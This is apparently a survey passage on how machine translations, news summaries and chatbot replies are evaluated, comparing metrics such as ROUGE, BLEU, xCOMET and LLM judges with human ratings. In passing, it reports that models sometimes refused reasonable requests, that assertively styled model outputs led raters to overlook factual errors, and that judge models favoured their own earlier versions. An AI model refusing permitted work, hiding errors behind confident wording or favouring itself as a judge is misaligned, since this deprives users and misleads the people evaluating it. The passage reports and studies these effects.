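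The lack of a significant difference in the remaining language pairs doesn't establish that the model is as good as a person. Most of these pairs had only 100 or 200 texts, so the test could easily miss a real difference. On the 2023 data, where people agreed more about major errors, Gemini came close to them for Chinese–English but not for English–German.

A standard set by better annotators is harder to match. Popov and colleagues had professional linguists annotate 600 English–Russian translations, two for each source text, under RATE, an error-marking scheme with five severity levels. Three experts annotated each translation, and two of the three annotations served as the standard. The researchers also compared people without translation training and WMT's original ESA annotators with this standard. To calculate F1, they matched spans that share characters. The last column of the table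 shows how often each annotator agreed with the experts' MQM scores about which of two translations was better.

| Annotator | Recall | Precision | F1 | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third expert | 47% | 44% | 46% | 75% |
| Untrained people, side by side | 39% | 47% | 43% | 68% |
| WMT's ESA annotators | 12% | 62% | 21% | 43% |
| ORBIT, three models combined | 60% | 46% | 52% | 69% |
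| ORBIT, GPT-5.4 | 52% | 46% | 49% | 67% |
| ESA guidelines as a prompt, GPT-5.4 | 27% | 55% | 36% | 54% |
| GEMBA-MQM, GPT-5.4 | 25% | 43% | 31% | 59% |
| xCOMET-XXL | 18% | 36% | 24% | 58% |

WMT's annotators found only about an eighth of the errors that the experts marked, although most of what they marked was correct. A model scored against their annotations will often lose precision for finding real errors that they missed. These omissions may partly explain the low scores in Task 2, though the evidence comes from only one language pair, English–Russian.

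ORBIT, Popov and colleagues' own method, found the errors that experts had marked slightly better than another expert did, at about a twentieth of the cost. Its prompt uses RATE's categories and examples that professional linguists had annotated together, which gave the model some guidance on what such annotators mark. The quality of the examples mattered, since GPT-5.2 did worse with examples from WMT's ESA annotations (an F1 of 37%) than with none (39%). The researchers chose ORBIT's settings by trying alternatives on the same 600 translations, so its results are probably a little better than they would be on new data.

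### Do the error scores rank translations as people do?

The table from *Beyond Prompts* also shows that annotators that are better at finding errors don't always rank translations better. ORBIT with GPT-5.4 had a higher F1 than the third expert, but the share of pairs it ranked correctly was eight percentage points lower. The ESA prompt found more of the experts' errors than GEMBA-MQM did but ranked no better. xCOMET was the worst of the automatic annotators at finding errors but ranked about as well as GEMBA-MQM, perhaps because it was also trained to predict scores. With 300 pairs, each ranking figure has a margin of error of about five points, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

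Another way to test error scores is to compare them with scores that a model gives directly. In WMT's 2025 score-prediction task, an entry called Q_MQM, which scores translations by their errors, had an SPA of 0.736 and a segment accuracy of 0.399. Qwen3-235B, asked directly for a score, had 0.790 and 0.368, so direct scoring was better for systems and error scoring for segments. These results are weak evidence about the two methods unless the models behind them are equally capable. The 0.054 difference in SPA could easily come from the models, since it is far smaller than the gap between GPT-4.1 and Mistral 7B with the same prompt in that evaluation.

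*FiRE* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares two kinds of score from the same model. On Japanese–Chinese translations, xCOMET-XL's direct score agreed with people's preferences in 65% of pairs, while its error-based score, apparently computed from the spans the model marks as errors, agreed in 29%. For the larger xCOMET-XXL, the figures were 66% and 33%.

Gao and colleagues tested only pairs in which people preferred one translation, so equal error scores counted as wrong. Agreement far below 50% therefore doesn't mean that the scores usually favoured the worse translation. GEMBA-MQM, run with the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, agreed with people on 30% of English–Chinese pairs, while the same model agreed on 64% when it saw both translations and picked the better one. If GEMBA-MQM's scores were right in 65% of the pairs where they differed, they must have been equal in about 54% of all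 pairs. Breaking those ties at random would raise agreement to 57%, so ties would account for most of the gap between 30% and 64%. They are still a weakness when someone has to choose between two translations.

Some methods, such as ESA, also mark errors before giving a direct score. TransRubric, the judge in *Hy-MT3*, lists the issues in a translation and their severity before it gives a score from 0 to 100, but its lead over an official entry that used the same Gemini model was negligible. Garland and Berger tried six kinds of prompt and chose one that asks only for a score, because it was the cheapest of those that separated good translations from bad about equally well. A list of errors may be useful to the translator, but neither result suggests that it makes the score much better.

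### Comparing translations one quality at a time

FiRE, the method Gao and colleagues propose, compares translations instead of counting their errors, but keeps some of the detail of an error list. A language model judges which of two translations is more faithful to the source, or whether they are equally faithful. In separate prompts, it makes the same comparison for fluency and for consistency of style, meaning how well the translation keeps the tone of the source. The translation that wins on more criteria wins overall. If they tie, faithfulness decides, then fluency, then style.

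To test this, three annotators per language pair compared translations two at a time, on each criterion and overall, for about 1,600 English–Chinese pairs and as many Russian–Chinese ones. The table shows agreement with the annotators' majority judgement for English–Chinese, again only for pairs where people had a preference. In M-MAD, another error-based method, several copies of a model debate the errors.

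| Criterion | GEMBA-MQM | M-MAD | FiRE (DeepSeek-R1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 38% | 46% | 65% |
| Fluency | 33% | 25% | 69% |
| Consistency of style | 3% | 19% | 61% |
| Overall | 42% | 44% | 65% |

FiRE's lead is largest on fluency and style, as expected if error lists miss differences between two acceptable sentences. GEMBA-MQM and M-MAD used older and weaker models in this comparison, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini. The weaker models don't fully explain FiRE's lead, because GEMBA-MQM did worse overall with GPT-4o and with DeepSeek-R1.

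The figure for style is misleading, however. People had a preference about style in only 466 of 1,568 pairs. They called the other 1,102 pairs equal, but FiRE did so for only 3% of those. Over all pairs, FiRE was right about style roughly 20% of the time, while a program that always answered "equal" would have been right 70% of the time. GEMBA-MQM, at 3%, almost never found the style differences that people saw, while FiRE found differences nearly everywhere. For faithfulness, where people had a preference more often, FiRE was right on about half of all pairs, compared with 35% for always answering "equal".

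The advantage also depends on the data. On WMT's 2024 English–German translations, FiRE with another reasoning model, QwQ-32B, led GEMBA-MQM by less than four points on every criterion, and xCOMET-XXL's direct score was slightly better overall. On the Japanese–Chinese translations from the same year, FiRE led by 25 points on fluency and 40 on style. In both cases the researchers derived the preferences from MQM scores, so they tested agreement with human annotators' error counts.

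Comparing translations in pairs has its own biases. On average, the models changed more than 30% of their English–Chinese judgements on single criteria when the two translations swapped places. The overall result was more stable. DeepSeek-R1 agreed with people on 65% of pairs in one order and 66% in the other. GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 also favoured translations by their own earlier versions more than people did, which is a good reason not to use a model to judge translations by related models.

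### A ranking of human translators

A plausible ranking based on error counts can still be hard to interpret. In *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task*, Kim, Park and Kim (2026) had GPT-4.1 mini check each translation three times. It checked for accuracy errors using the source and translation, for fluency errors using only the translation, and for inconsistent names and terms using the whole translated document. Each error received a severity from 1 to 4, and the score was the negative sum of the severities, so errors of severity 2, 1 and 3 gave a score of −6.

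In one Czech–German document about a workshop that made files, the translation called the workshop a brush factory in the headline and a grinding shop in the article. The consistency check caught this conflict, which can only be found by reading the two segments together. The accuracy check missed that both names were wrong, so the translation lost points for the inconsistency but not for the mistranslations. Over the whole test, the consistency check changed 10% of FACET's segment scores but did not change the systems' average ranking.

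FACET ranked human translations made by correcting machine output first or second in every language pair that had them, with an average rank of 1.3. Human translations written from scratch had an average rank of 13.3. The two averages cover mostly different languages, but Czech–German and Czech–Vietnamese had both kinds of translation, and for each pair FACET ranked the corrected one first and the one written from scratch 15th.

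Kim and colleagues offer two explanations. The corrected translations may be better, because someone improved a draft that was already good. Or the model may give better scores to translations that stay close to the source, as corrected machine output tends to, and mark a translator's freer choices as errors. Student annotators made that kind of mistake with the Chinese translation that replaced griffins with monsters. Both explanations predict the same ranking, so only human ratings of the same translations could distinguish them, and those ratings were not yet public when Kim and colleagues wrote.

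Older human ratings give reason to doubt FACET's rankings of professional translations, but they don't show that the rankings are wrong. In 2025, people rated translations that professionals wrote from scratch above those of every system for English–Estonian and English–Icelandic. In 2026, FACET ranked such translations ninth for English–Estonian and eighth for English–Icelandic. That would be a serious error if the professional translations were still better, but the newer systems may have overtaken them. The official 2026 results in *Hy-MT3* report how well metrics agreed with people, but not where people ranked the professional translations.

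## Summaries: overlap scores, factual errors and reader preference

Good summaries of the same text can cover different things, so an evaluation has to consider the choice of content as well as factual errors and readers' opinions. These criteria often favour different summaries. ROUGE, the usual overlap metric, measures only similarity to a reference.

### ROUGE before large language models

In *SummEval*, Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues (2020) compared 14 metrics with human ratings of news summaries. Sixteen models from 2017 to 2019 summarised 100 articles from CNN/DailyMail, a standard collection of news stories. Three experts rated each summary from 1 to 5 for coherence (whether the sentences build on one another), consistency (whether the article supports every statement), fluency (whether each sentence is well formed) and relevance (whether the summary keeps only the important content).

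The table shows Kendall's tau between the metrics' and the experts' rankings of the models. The reference-based metrics had 11 references per article, whereas most collections have one.

| Metric | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.16 | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.29 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| chrF | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.59 |
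| BERTScore | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.43 |
| Average length of passages copied from the article | 0.16 | 0.65 | 0.39 | 0.29 |

Assuming no ties, ROUGE-1 ranked about 76% of model pairs correctly for consistency and 63% for coherence. All these figures are uncertain because they are based on only 16 models.

ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 did surprisingly well on consistency for metrics that never use the article, probably because the summaries copied so much from it. The average length of copied passages, which doesn't depend on the references, predicted consistency better than either metric. Fabbri and colleagues point out that most models of the time took much of their wording from the article, and copied text is seldom false. A metric that predicts consistency for this reason may stop doing so once models can paraphrase accurately.

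The human ratings had problems too. Five crowd workers also rated every summary, and their average ratings had almost no correlation with the experts'. Agreement among the experts, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, rose from 0.41 to 0.71 after a second round in which they reconsidered large disagreements. They could see each other's scores in that round, so some of the improvement may be conformity.

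The experts rated the original references 3.26 for coherence and 3.77 for relevance, lower than the first three sentences of each article copied unchanged, which received 4.16 and 4.14. Each CNN/DailyMail reference is a paragraph made by joining the bullet points that the news site had published next to the article. Some include advertisements for other stories, such as an invitation to click for the latest Manchester United news.

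### Readers preferred summaries with low ROUGE scores

The first large language models made these weaknesses much more obvious. *News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3* (Goyal, Li and Durrett, 2022) compared three models. BRIO was trained on the reference summaries of the collection being tested, T0 was trained on many tasks that included these collections, and GPT-3 was only instructed to summarise the article in a given number of sentences.

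The researchers collected 100 new articles from CNN and 100 from the BBC. Three people per article saw all three summaries and picked the best and the worst, with ties allowed. They were given no definition of quality and judged by which summaries they would like to see when browsing the web. The table shows how often each model won the majority vote, and the models' ROUGE-L on older articles from the same two outlets.

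| Measure | BRIO | T0 | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN, best summary | 36% | 8% | 58% |
| CNN, worst summary | 24% | 67% | 9% |
| BBC, best summary | 20% | 30% | 57% |
| BBC, worst summary | 56% | 29% | 15% |
| ROUGE-L, older CNN articles | 31.4 | 28.5 | 24.7 |
| ROUGE-L, older BBC articles | 41.0 | 35.8 | 20.6 |

GPT-3 was the readers' favourite on both the CNN and BBC sets, but it had the lowest ROUGE-L on both. BRIO led it by 7 points on CNN and 20 on the BBC, and researchers had considered a difference of five ROUGE points large enough to reflect what people prefer. The votes and the ROUGE scores come from different articles, but that can hardly explain such a large reversal.

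BRIO and T0 scored well partly because they had learned to write like the references. Goyal and colleagues also tested on Newsroom, a collection T0 had not been trained on. T0's ROUGE-L was 4 to 15 points higher than GPT-3's on the three collections T0 had been trained on, but almost a point lower on Newsroom.

The researchers also tested seven metrics that don't use a reference, and none ranked the three models as readers did on both sets. Some of these metrics were trained on reference summaries as examples of good ones, so the references still influenced their scores.

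Readers clearly preferred GPT-3 on average, but all three agreed on it for fewer than 30% of the articles. Its summaries were also longer (about 68 words for CNN articles, compared with 58 for BRIO and 40 for T0), and readers may have liked the extra detail.

### The part played by poor references

Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization*, measured how bad the references were. They tested ten language models, some both with and without examples in the prompt, and two models trained on the references. Crowd workers read summaries of 100 articles from CNN/DailyMail and 100 from XSum, a collection of BBC stories. For each summary, they judged whether it was faithful to the article and rated its coherence and relevance from 1 to 5. The table includes Pegasus, one of the models trained on the references, and the best-known version of GPT-3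 that could follow instructions.

| Collection | Summary or metric | Faithful | Coherence | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail | Reference | 84% | 3.20 | 3.94 |
| | Pegasus | 97% | 3.93 | 4.38 |
| | GPT-3, instructions only | 99% | 4.15 | 4.60 |
| | *Tau of ROUGE-L with ratings* | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.72 |
| XSum | Reference | 37% | 4.13 | 3.00 |
| | Pegasus | 57% | 4.73 | 3.85 |
| | GPT-3, instructions only | 97% | 4.41 | 4.28 |
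| | *Tau of ROUGE-L with ratings* | −0.27 | 0.71 | 0.30 |

XSum's references are so unfaithful because its creators took the opening of each article as the reference and removed it from the text that models have to summarise. The opening may contain a name or number that doesn't appear in the rest of the article, so a model that imitates such references learns to add facts that are missing from its input. Even GPT-3's faithfulness fell from 97% to 77% when its prompt included five XSum references as examples.

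ROUGE-L agreed with people best where the references were good. Its Kendall's tau with human ratings was above 0.7 for relevance on CNN/DailyMail and coherence on XSum, where people rated the references about 4. The correlation was negative for faithfulness on XSum, where most references were unfaithful. A metric that measures similarity to an unfaithful reference will tend to give unfaithful summaries higher scores.

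To test this explanation, Zhang and colleagues paid freelance writers to summarise 50 articles from each collection in about 50 words. When they recalculated ROUGE-L for XSum with these summaries as references, its correlation with faithfulness changed from negative to clearly positive. The models and the metric were the same, so the original references must have caused much of the failure.

Good references still don't show which of two good summaries is better. The researchers asked six people to compare the freelancers' summaries with GPT-3's, keeping the average length almost equal. The votes split evenly, and the raters hardly agreed (an alpha of 0.07), although each had a fairly stable preference. The summaries differed mainly in style. The passages GPT-3 copied from the article averaged 12 words, compared with two for the freelancers. One freelancer who also worked as a rater paraphrased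 heavily but preferred GPT-3's summaries 57% of the time, so writers may not produce the kind of summary they most like to read.

### Covering the reference's content

Overlap in wording is a rough measure of overlap in content. Liu, Fabbri and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Gold Standard*, had people measure shared content directly for a dataset called RoSE. The researchers first split each reference into *atomic content units*, which are short single facts. Crowd workers then checked which of these facts each summary contained. The score is

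$$f = \frac{\text{units found in the summary}}{\text{all units from the reference}}$$

For the newspaper article about the runaway dog, the reference might be "A runaway dog held up traffic for an hour. Its owner has to pay a fine." This contains four units: the dog ran away, it held up traffic, the delay lasted an hour, and the owner has to pay a fine. A summary that mentions the escape, the fine and the postman who caught the dog scores 2/4, or 0.5. Mentioning the postman doesn't raise the score, even if readers find that detail interesting, because he isn't in the reference.

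Longer summaries have more room for matching facts, so Liu and colleagues also calculated a corrected score. If the summary has $|s|$ words and the reference has $|r|$, and the summary is the longer of the two, they multiply $f$ by

$$e^{(1-|s|/|r|)/\alpha}$$

and set $\alpha$ so that scores no longer correlate with length. The correction can change a ranking. A model called GSum had a score of 44.5 out of 100, slightly ahead of BRIO at 44.0, but its summaries averaged 78 words and BRIO's 70. After the correction, GSum had 34.9 and BRIO 37.2.

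Annotators agree more when they check a summary for single facts than when they rate how well it covers the article's important content. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement, was 0.76 for the content-unit scores, which come from checking single facts, but only 0.22 for the coverage ratings. Annotators giving coverage ratings saw the article but no reference summary. In other rating tasks, they rated how much they liked a summary without seeing the article, or how similar it was to the reference.

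The table shows how the ratings given with the article correlated with other measures, across 12 models that had trained on summarisation data.

| Measure compared with ratings given with the article | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|
| Ratings given without the article | 0.93 |
| Length of the summary | 0.88 |
| Content units shared with the reference, corrected for length | −0.09 |
| Rated similarity to the reference | −0.25 |

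Readers did not give higher ratings to models that covered more of the reference. Twelve models are too few to rule out a moderate correlation in either direction, but a strong positive one is unlikely.

The correlation of 0.93 casts doubt on using readers' ratings as the standard. People who haven't seen the article can't know whether a summary is accurate or omits something important, yet they ranked the models almost exactly as people with the article did. Some of this agreement may be legitimate, because readers can judge clarity without the article. But when Liu and colleagues looked at four annotators individually, an annotator's ratings with the article correlated at 0.40 with that annotator's own ratings without it, and at only 0.19 with other people's ratings with the article. This suggests that personal taste affected the ratings more than the article did, although each of the four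 had rated only about 20 examples.

The researchers also compared GPT-3 with three other models.

| Summary | Rating without the article | Rating with the article | Content units found | Average length in words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.72 | 3.76 | 27% | 69.5 |
| BART | 3.58 | 3.52 | 37% | 69.5 |
| BRIO | 3.51 | 3.49 | 43% | 66.4 |
| T0 | 3.33 | 3.24 | 30% | 61.6 |
| Reference | 2.85 | 2.94 | – | 54.9 |

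GPT-3's summaries had the highest ratings and the fewest content units. They were as long as BART's on average, so length can't explain why people rated them higher than BART's. The reference summaries were the shortest, which may partly explain their low ratings.

ROUGE measures shared content reasonably well but is a poor measure of readers' opinions. Across the 12 models, ROUGE-1 had a tau of 0.64 with the corrected content-unit scores and −0.21 with readers' ratings. For individual summaries, it also matched the uncorrected content-unit scores better than G-Eval, an LLM judge that used GPT-4 (a tau of 0.47 compared with 0.27). ROUGE-1 correctly ranked all 44 pairs of models with the largest differences in content-unit scores, but only six of the 11 pairs with the closest scores, which is about what guessing would achieve.

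Which measure to use depends on who decides what belongs in the summary. If an editor has written down what a briefing must contain, an evaluator can check for those content units in the model's summary. Readers' ratings are more relevant when readers can decide for themselves what interests them, because one journalist's bullet points are then a poor standard. Neither measure reliably detects false statements. A summary can contain every unit of the reference and add an invented fact, and a reader may like the summary without noticing the error.

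### Marking factual errors

Annotators count such mistakes by comparing each statement with the article. *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK* (Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov, 2021) defines seven types of error. The table illustrates them with invented sentences about the runaway dog.

| Type of error | Example |
|---|---|
| Wrong action or relation | The owner refused to pay the fine. |
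| Wrong person or thing | A horse held up traffic. |
| Wrong circumstance | The dog held up traffic for three hours. |
| Pronoun with a wrong or unclear meaning | The dog stopped a bus. It had to pay a fine. |
| Wrong link between statements | The dog ran out because its owner had to pay a fine. |
| Not in the article | The dog had escaped twice before. |
| Grammar that destroys the meaning | The dog traffic the owner fine. |

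A detail added to a summary is an error if the article doesn't support it, even if the detail is true. An example is the claim that a dog had escaped twice before, when the article mentions no earlier escapes.

Pagnoni and colleagues applied this scheme to 2,250 summaries by models that predate the use of GPT-3 for summarisation. Three crowd workers read each sentence in the context of the summary, decided whether it was factual and, if not, chose the types of error. On average, 91% of workers agreed with the majority about whether a sentence was factual, but they agreed less about the type of error. In an earlier trial, workers had rated whole summaries, but they agreed less and their ratings did not show where the errors were.

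At least one factual error appeared in 43% of the CNN/DailyMail summaries and 92% of the XSum summaries. ROUGE-1, an overlap metric, had a correlation of only 0.14 with factuality after the researchers controlled for differences between models and datasets. BERTScore's precision correlated more strongly, at 0.27, but the researchers calculated it against the article instead of a reference.

They also calculated a factuality score for each summary by averaging the scores of its sentences. If one of three sentences contains an error, the summary scores 0.67, whether that sentence has one error or four. Splitting the two correct sentences into four would raise the score to 0.80, even though the error would remain.

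### Two errors in 10 claims or three in 30

Counting claims instead of sentences would prevent that trick, but the result would still depend on how many claims the summary contains. Suppose two models summarise the same report. Summary A contains 10 claims and summary B contains 30.

| | Summary A | Summary B |
|---|---|---|
| False claims | 2 | 3 |
| True claims | 8 | 27 |
| False claims per 100 claims | 20 | 10 |
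| Contains at least one error | Yes | Yes |

Summary B has half the error density of summary A (10% of its claims are false, compared with 20%), but it contains more false claims in total. B is therefore safer for someone looking up a single fact, but it exposes someone who acts on the whole summary to more errors that could do harm.

B has one more false claim than A and 19 more true ones. B is the better choice if the extra true claims are useful and the extra error is harmless, but not if the claims are trivia and the error is a wrong dosage. Error density is the same in both cases. It also doesn't reflect the purpose of a summary, which is to save reading time.

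Padding lowers a summary's error density, just as it does a translation's. If 20 trivial but true claims were added to A, it would have 6.7 errors per 100 claims, fewer than B.

Simple error counts and the share of summaries with at least one error have the opposite bias and favour summaries that say little. If each claim has an independent 10% chance of being false, 35% of 10-claim summaries will be free of errors but only 4% of 30-claim summaries, although the error rate per claim is the same.

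Translation evaluation mostly avoids this problem because all systems translate the same source, but summaries of the same article can differ a lot in length. Average summary length ranged from 56 to 78 words across the 12 models in Liu and colleagues' comparison. Evaluators can set the same length limit for all models, or report the number of errors together with the number of claims and the share of important content covered. Severity weights like those in MQM would also help.

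### Errors that raters overlook

Asking people for an overall rating would be simpler, but it relies on them to take factual errors into account. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested whether they do. Only one of its three tasks was summarisation, using news articles from Curation Corpus. The others were writing product descriptions and answering how-to questions. The paper pools the results, so the figures may not hold for summaries alone.

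One group of crowd workers checked 900 texts, most of them by language models, for ten types of error. Another group rated the same texts from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they considered important. The researchers estimated that refusing a reasonable request lowered the rating most. Factual errors and misrepresenting the input (an article, for example) also lowered it, but by much less.

In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues used hidden instructions to make models write in a cautious or an assertive style. Crowd workers checked the texts for errors, and the researchers carefully checked a sample. The table leaves out texts in which the model refused the request.

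| Style | Factual errors, crowd | Factual errors, researchers | Input misrepresented, crowd | Input misrepresented, researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |

As the style became more assertive, the researchers found factual errors in more texts and the crowd found them in fewer. The crowd's rate was more than half the researchers' rate for cautious texts, but less than a tenth of it for assertive ones. The researchers checked roughly 60 texts per style and knew what they were testing, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the gap between them and the crowd is too large to be mainly due to chance.

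The cautious texts also tended to be shorter. Hosking and colleagues suggest that these texts contained fewer errors because they made fewer claims. The example with 10 and 30 claims shows the same effect of length.

When people mark errors in a text, their general impression of it can still affect what they mark. In one study, workers sometimes saw a response next to a request it did not belong to. They correctly marked the response as irrelevant, but they also marked more factual errors in it, even though the facts in the text were the same and they had been asked to judge each criterion separately. They may have decided that the response was bad and then assumed it was factually wrong.

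Workers who had just checked for errors gave overall ratings that reflected those errors more closely than the other group's ratings did. ESA relies on the same effect by having annotators mark errors before they rate a translation. Summary evaluators could use the same order when they want ratings to take accuracy into account.

The readers' preference for GPT-3's news summaries still stands despite these results. Goyal and colleagues rarely found factual errors when they inspected those summaries, so readers had few to overlook. Raters are more likely to overlook errors when a confident-sounding summary covers material they can't easily check.

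### Newer models and other kinds of text

*References Matter* (Casola, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested stronger models on a wider range of texts than earlier studies. It used 48 documents from 12 genres, each with five carefully written human summaries. Three computational linguistics students rated the human summaries and those by Claude 3.5, GPT-4o and two small open models, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3, on SummEval's four criteria. Claude's summaries averaged 4.75 for coherence and 4.26 for relevance, compared with 4.54 and 4.22 for the human ones.

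ROUGE, BLEU, METEOR, BERTScore and BLEURT (a metric trained on human ratings) correlated weakly or not at all with the students' ratings of individual summaries by these four models. Correlations were higher for the older models in SummEval, and adding references raised them. For the newer models, adding references made no difference or lowered the correlation slightly.

Part of the reason may be that the four models' ratings hardly differed. On every criterion, their averages were above 4 out of 5 and within half a point of one another. When differences are that small, random variation between raters can hide whatever a metric detects. Four models are also too few for a system-level correlation, so the study doesn't show whether ROUGE can still rank models. All four date from 2024, and if newer models are better, their ratings will be even closer together.

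Casola and colleagues tested how much model rankings depend on the choice of reference by repeatedly drawing one human summary per document as the reference and ranking the models each time. With BLEU and most versions of ROUGE, the rankings often changed with the reference. On the SummEval data, ROUGE needed five to ten references, with only the best match counted, to produce rankings as stable as BERTScore's with one.

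This instability is expected because good summaries share few words. When the researchers scored human summaries against other human summaries of the same document, ROUGE-L averaged only 25 to 29 out of 100 in the three collections they used. In their survey of recent conference papers on summarisation, 79% still reported ROUGE.

Scores for human and machine summaries are not directly comparable either. In *Not too long do read*, a 2025 study of very short summaries of scientific papers, human summaries scored higher than those by language models on BLEU, ROUGE and BERTScore, with other researchers' summaries as references. The human writers may have chosen better content or may just have had more in common with one another. They may also have read the full papers, while the models had only the abstracts.

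LLM judges don't need a reference summary, but their reliability varies. *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (2025) compared judges' ratings with people's on faithfulness, completeness and conciseness, in six domains and two languages. GPT-4o's agreement with people was the most stable across domains and languages, but no judge was best on all three criteria. Qwen 2.5, for example, was especially good at judging faithfulness. Testing a judge on one kind of text is therefore not enough to justify using it on another.

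Human ratings are also harder to obtain for long documents. A rater can check a news summary against a page of text in minutes, but has to read all of a long report to verify that its summary omits nothing important. *LLM-ReSum* (2026) compares 14 metrics with human judgements on seven datasets to investigate whether the metrics are valid across domains and document lengths.

Scoring summaries in languages other than English adds technical problems. ROUGE counts Finnish "talo" (house) and "talossa" (in the house) as different words unless software first reduces them to a common form. *Understanding LLM Behavior in Multi-Target Cross-Lingual Summarization* (2026) points out that many languages lack reliable software even for splitting text into words. The multilingual version of ROUGE supports only some languages, so scores may be missing or hard to compare.

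*LexLattice* (2026) scores legal summaries in 24 languages with an automatic version of content units. A language model splits the reference into single legal facts and marks each as covered, partly covered or missing. It also marks whether each part of the summary is relevant, and the final score is the harmonic mean of coverage and relevance. This score is much less sensitive to word endings than ROUGE, but it still depends on what content the reference includes. It doesn't test for invented facts, which matters little here because the systems copy their sentences from the source.

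According to *SteerEval* (2026), most research on summarisation metrics has focused on English, and metrics are often less reliable in other languages. It cites a study of eight languages in which overlap metrics and metrics based on small models correlated relatively weakly with human judgements, and another in which LLM judges behaved differently in Spanish and Basque. Human ratings could show which judges to trust in a given language, but *Comparing Approaches to Automatic Summarization in Less-Resourced Languages* (2025) notes that raters are hard to recruit for low-resource languages.

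## Dialogue: many valid replies, and counts of bad turns

Suppose someone calls the emergency services to report a break-in. *Investigating Evaluation of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems With Human Generated Multiple References* (Gupta, Mehri and colleagues, 2019) lists several sensible replies from the operator. The following table shows the word-overlap F1 of four other good replies when the reference is "When was this break-in?" The last row adds an invented bad reply.

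| Reply | Sensible? | F1 with the reference |
|---|---|---|
| I will send someone right away. | Yes | 0 |
| Was anything stolen? | Yes | 0.29 |
| Is anyone hurt or injured? | Yes | 0 |
| Is the perpetrator still inside the house? | Yes | 0 |
| Was this break-in fun? | No | 0.75 |

Three of the four good replies score zero, and the absurd one scores highest. Metrics that compare meanings, such as BERTScore, would help only a little, because an operator who sends a patrol car means something different from one who asks about the time.

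### Tests with one reference

Researchers nevertheless adopted BLEU and ROUGE from translation and summarisation to evaluate chatbots. In *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System*, Liu, Lowe and colleagues (2016) tested whether these metrics agree with human ratings. For each of 20 Twitter conversations and 20 Ubuntu technical support conversations, they collected five replies: one written by a person, one picked at random from other conversations, and three chosen or generated by programs. Computer science volunteers rated every reply from 1 to 5. The table shows the *Spearman correlation* (a Pearson correlation calculated on ranks instead of scores) between the ratings and each metric.

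| Metric | Twitter | Ubuntu support |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU, sequences of up to two words | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| BLEU, sequences of up to four words | 0.34 | 0.12 |
| METEOR, which also matches synonyms | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Similarity of averaged word embeddings | 0.23 | −0.14 |
| Half of the raters against the other half | 0.95 | 0.96 |

On the Ubuntu data, no metric reached the correlation of about 0.2 needed for statistical significance with 100 replies. Unreliable ratings can't explain this, since the two halves of the raters agreed almost perfectly.

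Even the correlation of 0.36 came partly from features that hardly affect quality. When Liu and colleagues removed punctuation and very common words such as "the", it fell to 0.20. Single-word BLEU averaged 0.10 for replies at least six words longer or shorter than the reference and 0.17 for the others, but people rated the two groups almost equally.

Twenty conversations per dataset is a small sample, and the programs were far weaker than current chatbots, so the exact figures matter little now. But the underlying problem doesn't depend on how good the chatbot is, as the emergency call shows. Liu and colleagues expected BLEU to do better when the content of the reply is fixed in advance and the program only has to put it into words, because that task is closer to translation.

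### More references

Gupta and colleagues tried to solve the problem by collecting more references. Crowd workers wrote four additional replies for each of 6,740 points in a collection of everyday English conversations. The researchers scored a chatbot's reply against each reference and kept the highest score, so a reply needed to resemble only one reference.

Using several references instead of one raised the Spearman correlation with human ratings from 0.03 to 0.21 for BLEU with sequences of up to two words, and from 0.07 to 0.22 for ROUGE-L. The correlation for the best metric, which compares embeddings, rose from 0.19 to 0.28. The extra references also corrected BLEU's ranking of replies written by people. These had scored below the replies of all three programs that generated text, but with several references they scored 0.16, compared with 0.11 for the best program.

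Correlations stopped improving at about eight references and were still low. A new reply can always differ from every reference. For example, if the operator replies "Where do you live?", that reply shares no word with any of the five good replies above and still scores zero. Gupta and colleagues point out that a message like "What did you do yesterday?" needs more references than "Would you like to dance?" because there are more ways to answer it.

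### Scores without a reference

*USR* (Mehri and Eskenazi, 2020) scores replies without a reference. It uses a language model trained further on the kind of conversation it will evaluate. To measure naturalness, it hides each word of a reply in turn and measures the probability the model assigns to that word. A second version of the model estimates whether the reply is the real next turn in the conversation or was drawn at random from elsewhere. A formula combines these measures into an overall score.

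Six dialogue researchers rated replies from two collections: Topical-Chat, in which people discuss facts they have been given, and PersonaChat, in which they play assigned characters. The table gives Spearman correlations with the overall ratings of single replies.

| Metric | Topical-Chat | PersonaChat |
|---|---|---|
| F1 on single words | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| BLEU | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.27 | 0.07 |
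| BERTScore | 0.32 | 0.17 |
| METEOR | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| USR | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| Average correlation between two annotators | 0.72 | 0.66 |

USR's scores agreed best with human ratings on both collections, though still far less than annotators agreed with each other. USR also ranked the systems in the same order as people did, but this is limited evidence because there were only five systems for Topical-Chat and four for PersonaChat. A random ordering of four systems would be right one time in 24. Four of the Topical-Chat systems were the same model with different settings, and the fifth was a person.

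Mehri and Eskenazi also showed that word overlap is easy to exploit. A program that always answered with the ten most common words and punctuation marks in Topical-Chat would score 3.6 points higher on F1 than a model trained on the data.

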